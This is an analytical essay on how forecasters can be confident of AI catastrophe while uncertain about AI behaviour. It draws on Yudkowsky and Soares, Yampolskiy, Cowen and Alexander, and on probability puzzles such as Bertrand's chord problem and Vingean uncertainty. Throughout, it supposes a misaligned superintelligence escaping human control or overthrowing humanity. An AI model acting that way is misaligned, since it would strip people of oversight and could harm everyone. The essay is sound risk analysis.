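# How to reconcile confidence in catastrophic AI outcomes with deep uncertainty about AI behaviour

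## What is claimed and what kinds of uncertainty are involved

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would exceed every human at almost every mental task. Nobody knows how its arrival would turn out for humanity, but people who work on the question often give their answer as a single number, p(doom). Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), describes it as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and the guesses range from about one per cent to more than 99. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Here, "catastrophe" means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI.

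Some forecasters at the top of that range make two claims that appear to contradict each other. They say that nobody can know what a superintelligence would want or do, but also that building one would almost certainly end in catastrophe. The first claim expresses deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or even the full list of outcomes.

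### Two versions of the pair of claims

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on superintelligence since 2001, and Soares is its president. They claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they do not mean this as hyperbole.

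In the same introduction, they say they do not know when superintelligence will arrive or whether progress will stall first. They expect the AI to have "weird, strange, alien preferences" but do not say what those preferences will be. The middle of the book tells a story in which one AI ends the world, and they present only the ending as a prediction. They argue that some things about the future are easy to predict even though others are hard, and that what happens to people once someone builds a superintelligence is one of the easy ones. On the book's companion website, under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they answer "In some respects, but not in every respect", and give the example of a chess program that anyone can predict will win, even though a human cannot foresee its moves.

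Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes stronger claims about both catastrophic outcomes and the unpredictability of AI behaviour. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he sets out to prove that no one can "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even knowing its ultimate goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

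At most, this argument shows that no human can predict every decision an AI system makes. Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random prediction is possible. He also grants that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, just as they can predict ordinary physical processes without tracking individual atoms. In 2019 he drew only the modest conclusion that completely safe AI is impossible but safer AI is still worth pursuing.

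Roman Yampolskiy put p(doom) close to 100 per cent at a conference in December 2025, The Strategist reported in *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025). In an interview that Digital Disruption published as *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked whether he really put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a hundred years at 99.99 per cent, and he replied, "Keep adding nines." He then gave two reasons: developers are on course to build superintelligence, perhaps within a few years, and nobody has any idea how to control it. He compares controlling it to building a perpetual motion machine, because it would need a safety mechanism that never fails, however capable the AI becomes and whoever attacks it.

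In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilisation within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy answers that controlling it is impossible. Within a few minutes, Fridman also asks how the AI might kill people. Yampolskiy replies that Fridman is really only asking how he, Yampolskiy, would do it, and that a superintelligence would come up with something completely new. He says that squirrels plotting against humans would never think of the methods humans have.

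On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Nate Hagens asked Yampolskiy on 1 September 2026 whether his odds of extinction had changed. Yampolskiy said that the 99 per cent figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the individual nines do not correspond to properties of any model. The show notes, The Great Simplification's *Don’t Build Gods*, describe the passage as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast". This clarifies the figure, but makes it about control rather than extinction. Yampolskiy told Hagens that once control fails, it is "a question of time" before the AI does something with humanity, and in the Fridman conversation he allowed that it might keep people safe and powerless, like animals in a zoo. Permanent loss of control would count as catastrophe in the sense used here, but it would not confirm Yudkowsky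 and Soares's prediction that everyone dies.

### The objection

A serious objection to confident predictions of AI catastrophe is that someone who does not know what an AI will do cannot know that it will kill everyone. An AI might kill everyone, ignore everyone or serve everyone, and a forecaster who claims not to know what it will do is admitting not to know which of these will happen. Predicting outcomes instead of actions does not obviously help, because the outcome is just the combined result of the actions. Yampolskiy makes his own position harder to defend by saying that a far smarter mind may act for reasons humans cannot comprehend. If so, human arguments about its reasons for harming people also deserve less trust.

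On this view, ignorance should pull a person's confidence away from both extremes. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a critical review of the book, accepts this and argues against the reviewer that the difficulty of knowing how AI will go counts against extreme confidence in safety just as it does against extreme confidence in doom. This seems right, and it applies to the many people who conclude from "nobody can foresee this" that "there is little to worry about".

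The same writer offers Yudkowsky and Soares a less convincing defence, which is that their book argues that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but does not argue that readers should be more than 90 per cent confident of this. These are different claims, but someone who flatly asserts the first, denies exaggerating and calls it an easy call has expressed very high confidence in it, so the question of what supports that confidence remains.

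### Four things a person may not know

A better reply first identifies what the forecaster doesn't know. The possibilities include the AI's internal workings, its goals, its particular actions and the final result for humanity.

The least disputed kind of uncertainty is about how AI systems work internally. A modern AI is a neural network, which Yampolskiy described to The Great Simplification as essentially a large matrix of numbers. A researcher may find one cell that responds to faces, but that does little to explain how the whole network reaches a decision. This matters for anyone who wants a guarantee of safety, but it does not by itself rule out prediction, since people predict one another's behaviour every day without knowing anything about the neurons involved.

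Uncertainty about an AI's goals is separate from uncertainty about its actions. Yampolskiy's proof about actions applies even when people know the AI's ultimate goals. He notes in the same paper that, in practice, people may know the goal only in an abstract form, such as "make the world better", or may not know it precisely at all. Yudkowsky and Soares, who title one of their chapters "You Don't Get What You Train For", see ignorance of the goals as a major part of the danger.

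Gizmodo quotes a passage by Yudkowsky that illustrates the difference between predicting actions and predicting results. In it, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. If the friend had lived on the other side of town, every turn would have been different, but his prediction would have been just as good.

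So it is sometimes possible to predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. But the passenger in this story knows where the driver means to go. If he didn't, he could say only that she would probably get there. Similarly, the companion website claims only that the smarter an AI is, the easier it becomes to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. To forecast whether humans will survive when the destination is unknown, a forecaster also needs some reason to think that most destinations are bad for people, and neither the chess program nor the drive to the airport gives one.

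### The lottery ticket

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. An *event* is anything that may or may not happen, and it can be narrow ("ticket 482,113 wins") or broad ("some ticket other than mine wins"). A *partition* is a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen. The probabilities of these outcomes add up to 1, and the probability of a broad event is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes it covers. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event if another happens; in symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(B) > 0.

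In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the partition has a million outcomes, each with probability 0.000001. Someone who holds one ticket loses in 999,999 of them, so "I lose" has probability 0.999999. Any guess at the winning number has only a one in a million chance of being right. The holder can therefore consistently be almost certain of the broad event (losing) while knowing almost nothing about the detail (which ticket wins).

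Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use the lottery for this purpose, along with an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but almost all the paths the molecules could take lead to a melted cube. These examples answer the objection in its simplest form, since they show that someone can be unable to say what a system will do and still be nearly sure how it will end.

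A lottery ticket holder is not in a state of deep uncertainty, because she knows every possible outcome, which outcomes count as losing, and that the organisers designed the draw to give each ticket the same chance. Physics provides similar knowledge in the ice cube example. For superintelligence, nobody knows all the possible outcomes or their probabilities. A sceptic can also use the lottery to argue the opposite: of all the things an AI might do with its abilities, wiping out one particular species is like a single ticket, which will probably lose. The arithmetic is equally valid in both arguments. The two sides disagree about whether catastrophe covers a broad or a narrow set of the possible outcomes, and the lottery analogy can't settle that.

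The form of such arguments can make them seem stronger than they are. The essay *disjunctions antipredictions etc* gives the example of an argument that an AI that improves itself explosively will probably need either less than a week or more than a century, because the range in between is a small part of a logarithmic scale running from the shortest meaningful time to the age of the universe. The essay calls this a naive version, and notes that a forecast can sound startling while doing little more than expressing ignorance as an even spread of probability. The result also depends on the choice of a logarithmic scale. Spreading probability evenly over days instead would give nearly all of it to "more than a century" and almost none to "less than a week".

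A reviewer in Lawfare names three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to align an AI (to give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These are factual questions, and showing that most possibilities end in catastrophe would require answering them or very similar ones.

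### "If anyone builds it" and "by 2100"

Much confusion about p(doom) comes from mixing up two forecasts. The conditional forecast is the probability of catastrophe *if* someone builds superintelligence with present methods. The unconditional forecast is the probability of catastrophe by some date, such as 2100, whatever people decide to build. The conditional probability can be very high while the unconditional one is moderate.

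Some invented figures show how. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that someone builds superintelligence with present methods in time for the consequences to arrive by 2100. She gives 0.95 to catastrophe by 2100 if so, and 0.02 if not, to cover other AI systems. Then:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.485

A second forecaster thinks it 0.95 likely that someone builds superintelligence. He gives catastrophe a probability of only 0.5 if that happens and, like the first forecaster, 0.02 if it doesn't. His p(doom) is therefore 0.476, almost the same as the first forecaster's, but the two disagree sharply about what superintelligence would do.

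Yudkowsky and Soares make the conditional claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI. They don't predict extinction by a certain year, and they tell readers that they are not doomed, since humanity could still decide not to build it. Their precedent is nuclear war, which many people in the 1950s expected and which has not happened, in their view because people worked hard to prevent it.

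Yampolskiy's position is harder to classify. His claim that "If we build general superintelligence, we would not be able to control it" is conditional, but the 99.99 per cent that Digital Disruption put to him, and that he wanted to raise, concerned extinction within a hundred years. That figure requires the chance that humanity avoids both superintelligence and every other route to extinction by AI to be below one in ten thousand. He calls the chance that people settle for narrower tools "tiny", but in the same interview he hopes that self-interest will lead developers to stop, and sees a small possibility that better coordination would help. That hope is hard to reconcile with odds of one in ten thousand, and a proof that software cannot be controlled would not settle what governments and companies will choose to do. His figure is much easier to defend as a conditional, which is roughly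 how he explained it in September 2026.

Even when the condition holds, the probability depends on the time frame, and Yampolskiy was right to ask Fridman for one first. A safety mechanism with a constant 1 per cent chance of failing each year (again an invented figure) has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a century, and over a thousand years failure is close to certain. Whether one failure would be enough to end human control is a separate question.

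Anyone judging a forecast like these, or the opposite forecast that the risk must be small because nobody can foresee what an AI will do, has a series of questions to answer:

1. What follows from uncertainty alone, before any argument about AI?
2. When can someone predict that a more capable agent will get what it aims at, without predicting its moves?
3. If nobody knows what the AI aims at, why should its success harm people?
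4. Does catastrophe need several things to go wrong, or does safety need several things to go right, and how do the probabilities combine?
5. How much should the forecaster allow for the chance that the argument is mistaken?
6. Do the forecaster's various credences agree with one another?
7. How does the forecast compare with surveys, forecasting tournaments and events so far?
8. If no single probability survives all this, how should people decide what to do?

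## What follows from uncertainty alone

Some people conclude from the uncertainty about advanced AI that the danger is small, and others conclude that it is enormous. Both groups draw a conclusion about the world from their own ignorance, and we can test that inference without settling any question about AI.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

In his much-discussed essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that our ignorance about where AI will lead is a reason for calm. He observes that almost no living American has experienced truly radical technological change, and he thinks AI will end that. He also holds that nobody foresaw where earlier changes of this size would lead. The first users of the printing press had no real idea that it would help bring about the industrial revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and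 Hitler, and people were no better at foreseeing the effects of fire or fossil fuels. He infers that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of AI, and therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

He also argues that people who debate the distant future for long enough will grow more pessimistic, whatever the evidence, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how a changed society holds together. He thinks that people who have argued themselves into worrying about extinction are under an "illusion of predictability".

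Cowen accepts that things could go wrong, and he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. Uncertainty is only one of his reasons for concluding that society should "take the plunge". He also thinks that the period of stability is ending anyway and that AI could bring immense benefits. He sees no realistic prospect of international agreement, and he does not want America to wait while China goes ahead. In an episode of the podcast EconTalk, which he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who worry about AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom because of a risk that is far from certain.

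Some of this is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the sort of forecast he says nobody can make. His examples illustrate unpredictability, but he also points out that anyone replaying history would choose the printing press again and that fire was worth having, which invites readers to expect the same of AI. This argument may be a good one, but it relies on past cases rather than on uncertainty.

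### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. He thinks people had long made the same mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. They had no idea when it would come, so they assumed it was far off, and then AI moved faster than most of them expected. Alexander puts the probability that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent, so he also thinks humanity is more likely than not to survive, but he objects to inferring this from uncertainty.

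This summary of Cowen leaves out his premises about stability, benefits and China. But those premises concern whether to build AI at a given level of risk and don't show how large the risk is. Cowen describes its size only as a "distant possibility", and Alexander asks whether that means 33 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Alexander then tries three ways of making the argument work.

One way to argue from uncertainty to safety is to appeal to a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. On this argument, nothing has killed off humanity so far, so anyone who predicts that something will needs strong evidence, and under deep uncertainty nobody has any. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that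 the ship was harmless. There is no base rate for alien starships, and he thinks there is none for AI more capable than humans either.

Another way is to treat extinction as one scenario among a hundred and give it a probability of 1 per cent. The aliens might want to study humans, share their technology, buy some uranium or settle on Venus, and a longer list could push "they kill everyone" below half a per cent. Alexander objects that the scenarios on such a list are not equally detailed or equally likely. He imagines aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, and asks whether that should count as one scenario in the same way as "the aliens want to study us". The same method can also make death look almost certain, if someone lists 99 ways for the aliens to kill everyone and only one in which "they leave in peace".

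The remaining way is to hold that a scenario has no chance of happening unless someone can prove it. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and told the public that there was no evidence it did. There was also no evidence that it didn't, and it turned out to spread easily. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if people have looked where they would probably have found evidence if the claim were true.

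Every argument of this form also fails for a general reason. Someone who knows nothing about whether a claim is true also knows nothing about whether its negation is true. If unpredictability made "AI causes human extinction" improbable, it would also make "AI does not cause human extinction" improbable, because nobody can foresee that future either. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both be small. A pessimist who argues that nobody knows what AI will do, and that it will therefore probably kill everyone, runs into the same problem.

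### What survives of Cowen's argument

Cowen is right to doubt detailed stories. Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, since P(A and B) is at most P(A). An account in which an AI escapes from a particular laboratory in a particular year and releases a particular virus deserves very little credence. But "AI causes human extinction" is a broad event, like losing a lottery, because it covers every story with that ending.

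Suppose there are a thousand detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.001. Each is a distant possibility in Cowen's sense. If five end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 0.005, and if nine hundred do, it is 0.9. Being agnostic about each future leaves open how many of them end in extinction.

Cowen is also right that people who want to convince others that the risk is high should give an argument, but so should people who want to convince them that it is low.

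### The fifty per cent rule and the principle of indifference

Alexander thinks that someone who is totally uncertain whether a claim is true should give it a 50 per cent chance. His example is the claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic". In his view, anyone who gives a different figure can't claim to be relying on uncertainty alone. The rule has some appeal, because someone who understands neither word has no more reason to say yes than no.

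It is a special case of the *principle of indifference*: without reason to favour any outcome, each gets the same probability. If a partition has n outcomes, each one gets 1/n. The difficulty is that the answer depends on the partition, and the principle does not determine which partition to use. Here are four ways to list what AI might do:

| List of outcomes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
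| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Human extinction; humans survive but permanently lose control; neither | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe; 99 different futures without one | 1/100 |
| 99 different catastrophes; no catastrophe | 99/100 |

All four are proper partitions, and someone with no information has no reason to prefer any of them. Alexander refused to give equal weight to a hundred alien scenarios because they might differ in detail and likelihood, and the same objection applies to a list of two.

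Applying the 50 per cent rule to several statements at once also leads to contradictions. The second row of the table has three outcomes that exclude one another, and giving each of them 50 per cent makes a total of 150. Statements that don't exclude one another cause a different problem. Let A be "bloxors are greeblic" and B be "bloxors are heavy". Someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to give 1/2 to A, to B and to the combined statement "A and B". But then:

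P(A and not B) = P(A) − P(A and B) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0

So this person, who claims to know nothing about bloxors, is certain that no light bloxors are greeblic.

On a more charitable reading, 50 per cent is only a starting point for someone who understands nothing about a question, including the words in it. Nobody who can follow a debate about AI is in that position. Alexander doesn't use the rule when he has other information. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. His 33 per cent for extinction comes from thinking about the question a lot. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify 50 per cent or, as he rightly says, 1 per cent.

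### Bertrand's chord problem

The principle needs more than the right list of possibilities, even if that list divides them as finely as it can. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in 1889 with a simple question in geometry. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. If someone draws a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

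Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle is then at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre. There are at least three reasonable ways to choose a chord at random:

- **Choose two points on the circle.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at one of the points. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the other point is on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
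- **Choose a distance from the centre.** Pick any direction, and then a distance between 0 and 1 for the chord's midpoint, with all distances equally likely. Half of these distances are below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
- **Choose a midpoint anywhere inside the circle.** The midpoint has to fall inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2. This has (1/2)² = 1/4 of the area of the large circle, so the probability is 1/4.

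None of these calculations contains a mistake. Each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and an even spread over one quantity is uneven over another. For example, midpoints spread evenly by area fall near the centre less often than midpoints spread evenly by distance. Similarly, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over days spreads it unevenly over a logarithmic scale of time. Dividing the possibilities more finely does not help, because all three methods already allow for infinitely many chords.

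The problem has a single answer once we know how the chord is produced. If a machine spins a fair pointer twice and joins the two places where it stops, the answer is 1/3. Arguing that most possible AI goals are dangerous requires similar knowledge of how training selects among them.

### How the wording of a question moves the number

People's actual judgments also depend on the list of outcomes they have in mind, even when they don't notice that they have one. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two outcomes (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. An equal split gives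 Sunday a probability of 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second. People's judgments moved towards the figure that matched the wording they were given. Psychologists call this effect *partition dependence*.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) collected the original numbers before repeating the experiments. One of the 2003 studies used the weather question and similar questions about a lacrosse title and a share price. When the wording suggested a long list of outcomes, 49 per cent of answers matched an equal split over that list, compared with 19 per cent when the wording suggested two outcomes. The groups had only 53 and 41 people.

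The long-list wording can also raise people's answers. In another study, participants estimated the probability that the warmest day of the week would fall between Monday and Friday. An equal split over seven days gives 5/7, or about 0.71, and the wording that suggested seven outcomes raised the average answer from 0.61 to 0.72. The effect persisted when people had relevant information. Participants in a further study read an excerpt from a job applicant's recommendation letter and judged her chance of getting an offer. The median was 0.40 with the two-outcome wording and 0.23 with the wording that compared her to the other applicants.

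In their own experiment, with 603 Americans, Ding and Feldman found the effect again, though weaker, for the weather, lacrosse, weekday and job questions. They found no consistent support for it when they asked whether one company's shares would rise more than any others in the Dow Jones index, or when they offered a choice between a sure payment and a bet on that event. They call the replication mostly successful, while an online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists it as mixed. Both failures involved the same event, so the effect is probably real but does not appear with every topic.

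*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards an equal split over whatever outcomes the researchers had listed. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. It also appeared in experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping other people state their probabilities.

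A simple formula shows how much this could matter for p(doom). In the model described in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a person's stated probability is a mixture of the support they see for an event and a prior belief that treats all the outcomes alike. If w is the weight on the evidence, a basic version is:

stated probability = w × (probability supported by the evidence) + (1 − w) × 1/n

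Suppose that someone's evidence supports a probability of 0.10 for catastrophe, and that w is 0.6 (both figures are invented). If the question suggests two outcomes, this person will answer 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26. With the same evidence, the answer is 0.10 for ten outcomes and 0.064 for a hundred. Asking for a range doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities* reports two studies in which the lower and upper probabilities that untrained people gave also depended on the number of outcomes suggested.

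Describing an event in more detail can also make it seem more probable. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58 per cent. When the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73. Breaking an event into its parts is called *unpacking*.

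This gives some support to Cowen's suspicion that people can talk themselves into pessimism. Someone who spends years distinguishing ways AI might kill everyone will probably give those outcomes too much weight, because they have unpacked only one side of the question. People can make the same error in the other direction if they spend years listing the diseases AI might cure and the industries it might improve. A forecaster can guard against both errors by unpacking the good outcomes as thoroughly as the bad ones.

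### Rival reference classes

A forecaster who distrusts lists of outcomes may instead ask how often similar things have gone badly. This requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. The *reference-class problem* is that any event belongs to many such sets, which often give different frequencies. For example, a sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with other sixty-year-olds, other smokers and other runners, and these groups have different death rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is practical for a life insurer with millions of records, but the narrowest class for superintelligence is empty, and there are many ways to widen it.

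Alexander gives two examples that produce opposite answers. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed humanity, so the base rate looks like about 0 per cent. But about a dozen times, a species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*. By his count the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. He offers this example only to counter the argument from inventions. Users of the forum LessWrong call such exchanges "reference class tennis" and advise against them.

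More careful statistics still give very different estimates from the two records. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to avoid estimates of exactly 0 or 1 from a short record. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next case. For inventions this is 1/102, or about 1 per cent, and for successor species it is 13/14, or about 93 per cent. Averaging the two gives 47 per cent, but putting nine-tenths of the weight on inventions gives 10 per cent. Neither record shows what the weights should be. The rule also relies on the principle of indifference, because it assumes that every underlying frequency was equally likely to begin with.

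Neither class fits AI very well. None of the hundred inventions could make plans or outthink its inventors, and those abilities are what worry people most about superintelligence. Any record that people could compile would also show zero extinctions, because nobody would be left to compile one after an invention killed everyone.

The comparison with successor species does cover greater intelligence, but no earlier species designed its successor or could test it beforehand. "Wiped out" is also too strong. When a population slowly evolves into a new species, the old one disappears without being killed off, so some of the dozen cases may reflect how biologists name fossils more than conflict between species.

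Base rates may still be a useful fallback if a more detailed argument fails. But to choose a reference class, a forecaster has to decide which features of AI matter, such as whether it will pursue goals of its own or whether people will be able to correct mistakes after they release it. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent because AI is another invention has already taken a position on these questions, and so has someone who puts it at 93 per cent because AI is a more intelligent successor. Their shared uncertainty supports neither number, so each needs an argument about how AI will behave.

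## Predicting that a more capable agent wins without predicting its moves

If an AI is far better than people at achieving its goals, a forecaster may be able to predict its success without knowing how it will succeed. The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had a sequel in mind about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to invent a character's thoughts, and so cannot portray a mind that thinks of things the author never could.

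*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, generalizes this into *Vinge's principle*, the rule that nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do. (An agent is anything that selects its actions for their results.) Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence uses the same reasoning. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue's could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew that it would select moves that led towards winning.

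The principle applies only to what people can work out for themselves, since someone with a second copy of the program could predict its moves by running it.

*Vingean uncertainty* is the state of mind in which an observer, as an agent becomes more capable, becomes less confident of its exact actions and more confident that it will get what it aims at. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains why this combination can look suspicious, using an imagined chess game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his guesses about individual moves, but it does lead him to expect Kasparov to win.

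### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes the puzzle more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose an amateur playing against Deep Blue writes down, before each of its moves, a probability for every move it could make. RandomBlue has no chess skill of its own. It picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If she gives a knight move a 30 per cent chance, RandomBlue makes that move 30 per cent of the time.

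Her beliefs about the next move are therefore the same whichever program she faces, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how both expectations can be reasonable. In each position, the amateur notices one natural move and one odd-looking move. She gives the odd move a probability of 0.05, and she is well calibrated, so Deep Blue plays it in 5 per cent of positions. Suppose Deep Blue always plays the better of the two moves. It then plays the odd move only when it is better, but she cannot tell which positions those are.

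RandomBlue plays the odd move as often as Deep Blue, but at random times. Each program averages two odd moves in a forty-move game. Deep Blue's are strong, while 95 per cent of RandomBlue's are mistakes because the natural move was better. The amateur's probabilities describe how often each program plays odd moves, but not whether it plays them at the right time.

This gap exists only because she cannot compute all the consequences of the rules of chess. A *logically omniscient* reasoner, who could compute them all, would know exactly when the odd move was better and would give it a probability of 1 in those positions and 0 in the others. RandomBlue, drawing from her probabilities, would then play exactly like Deep Blue, and she would expect the same result against both.

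In this example, a surprising move means different things from different players. If Deep Blue plays the odd move, the amateur learns that it was the better one and that her position is worse than she thought. If RandomBlue plays it, there is a 95 per cent chance that it helps her. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a similar explanation of why a surprising move from a stronger player is bad news, using Stockfish 17, a modern chess engine that no human can match. The rules of chess determine where every sequence of moves leads, but nobody can trace all the sequences. The stronger player's move therefore shows the weaker player a consequence of the rules that she did not know.

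A reader objected in a forum discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, that coins also seem to combine unpredictable steps with a predictable outcome. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that a long series will come up heads about half the time. Coins are not intelligent, so the reader has a fair point that this combination is not a mark of intelligence. But the coin's total is predictable because chance variations tend to cancel out. RandomBlue's moves also come from chance, and it loses. To predict that Deep Blue wins, the amateur needs evidence that something selects its moves for their effect on the result. A forecaster who applies this reasoning to an AI needs the same kind of evidence.

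### How large a gap gives how much confidence

Chess players measure differences in skill with the Elo rating system. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect half a point. If B is rated 800 points higher than A, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101, or about 1 per cent. That could mean that A wins about one game in a hundred, or draws two and wins none. Someone who knows only the two ratings can be about as confident that B will come out ahead as someone who has studied the game for years, because neither needs to predict the moves.

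Confidence that the stronger side will win falls quickly as the gap in skill narrows. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9 per cent of the available score, and one rated 100 points below can expect 36 per cent.

These predictions are trustworthy because ratings summarise the results of many games. Nobody has a rating for steering the future of the world, and getting one would require actual contests over it. The formula shows how a skill gap can justify near certainty about a result, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the gap between humanity and a superintelligence would be.

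To get from "more capable" to "almost certain to win", a forecaster needs four things:

1. a large gap in skill;
2. a domain in which skill decides the result;
3. no handicap large enough to offset the gap;
4. knowledge of what the agent aims at.

Chess against Stockfish has all four, but it is much less clear that they hold for advanced AI.

### Is the gap large?

A superintelligence is by definition smarter than every human, but not necessarily by much. A chess program rated 100 Elo points above the human champion would also be better than every human, but the champion would still take more than a third of the points in a match against it. If Anyone Builds It claims that an AI's success becomes easier to predict as the AI gets smarter. This is plausible for systems far beyond human ability, but it gives less support to a confident forecast about the first systems to overtake people, which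 may decide whether humanity keeps control.

It is also unclear who the players would be. An AI that wanted to take control would face governments, companies and billions of people, many of them using other AI systems. These opponents might coordinate badly, which would help the AI, but they would be more formidable than one person at a chessboard. There might also be several superintelligences with different aims. A forecaster who knew only that each of them outclasses humans could not predict which would prevail, just as someone who knew only that two chess engines can beat Kasparov could not predict which would beat the other. The forecaster might still be able to predict that humans would not decide the outcome.

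### Does skill decide the result?

In noughts and crosses, any careful adult can force a draw against a superintelligence. Arbital allows that people may already know the best way to play in a very simple, closed domain, so a smarter player can't improve on it. Nor does any amount of intelligence help someone choose the winning number in a fair lottery.

Some systems are also hard to predict even though they follow simple rules. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), a page for the research group AI Impacts, analyses an idealised pinball table with three round discs near the top. The ball moves without friction at a constant speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

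Suppose that the ball's path is a tiny distance d to one side of where the player intended. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R, where R is the disc's radius. The bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disc, the error has grown to at least 2L × d/R. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With discs of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the factor is 5, and after N bounces:

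error ≥ 5^N × initial error

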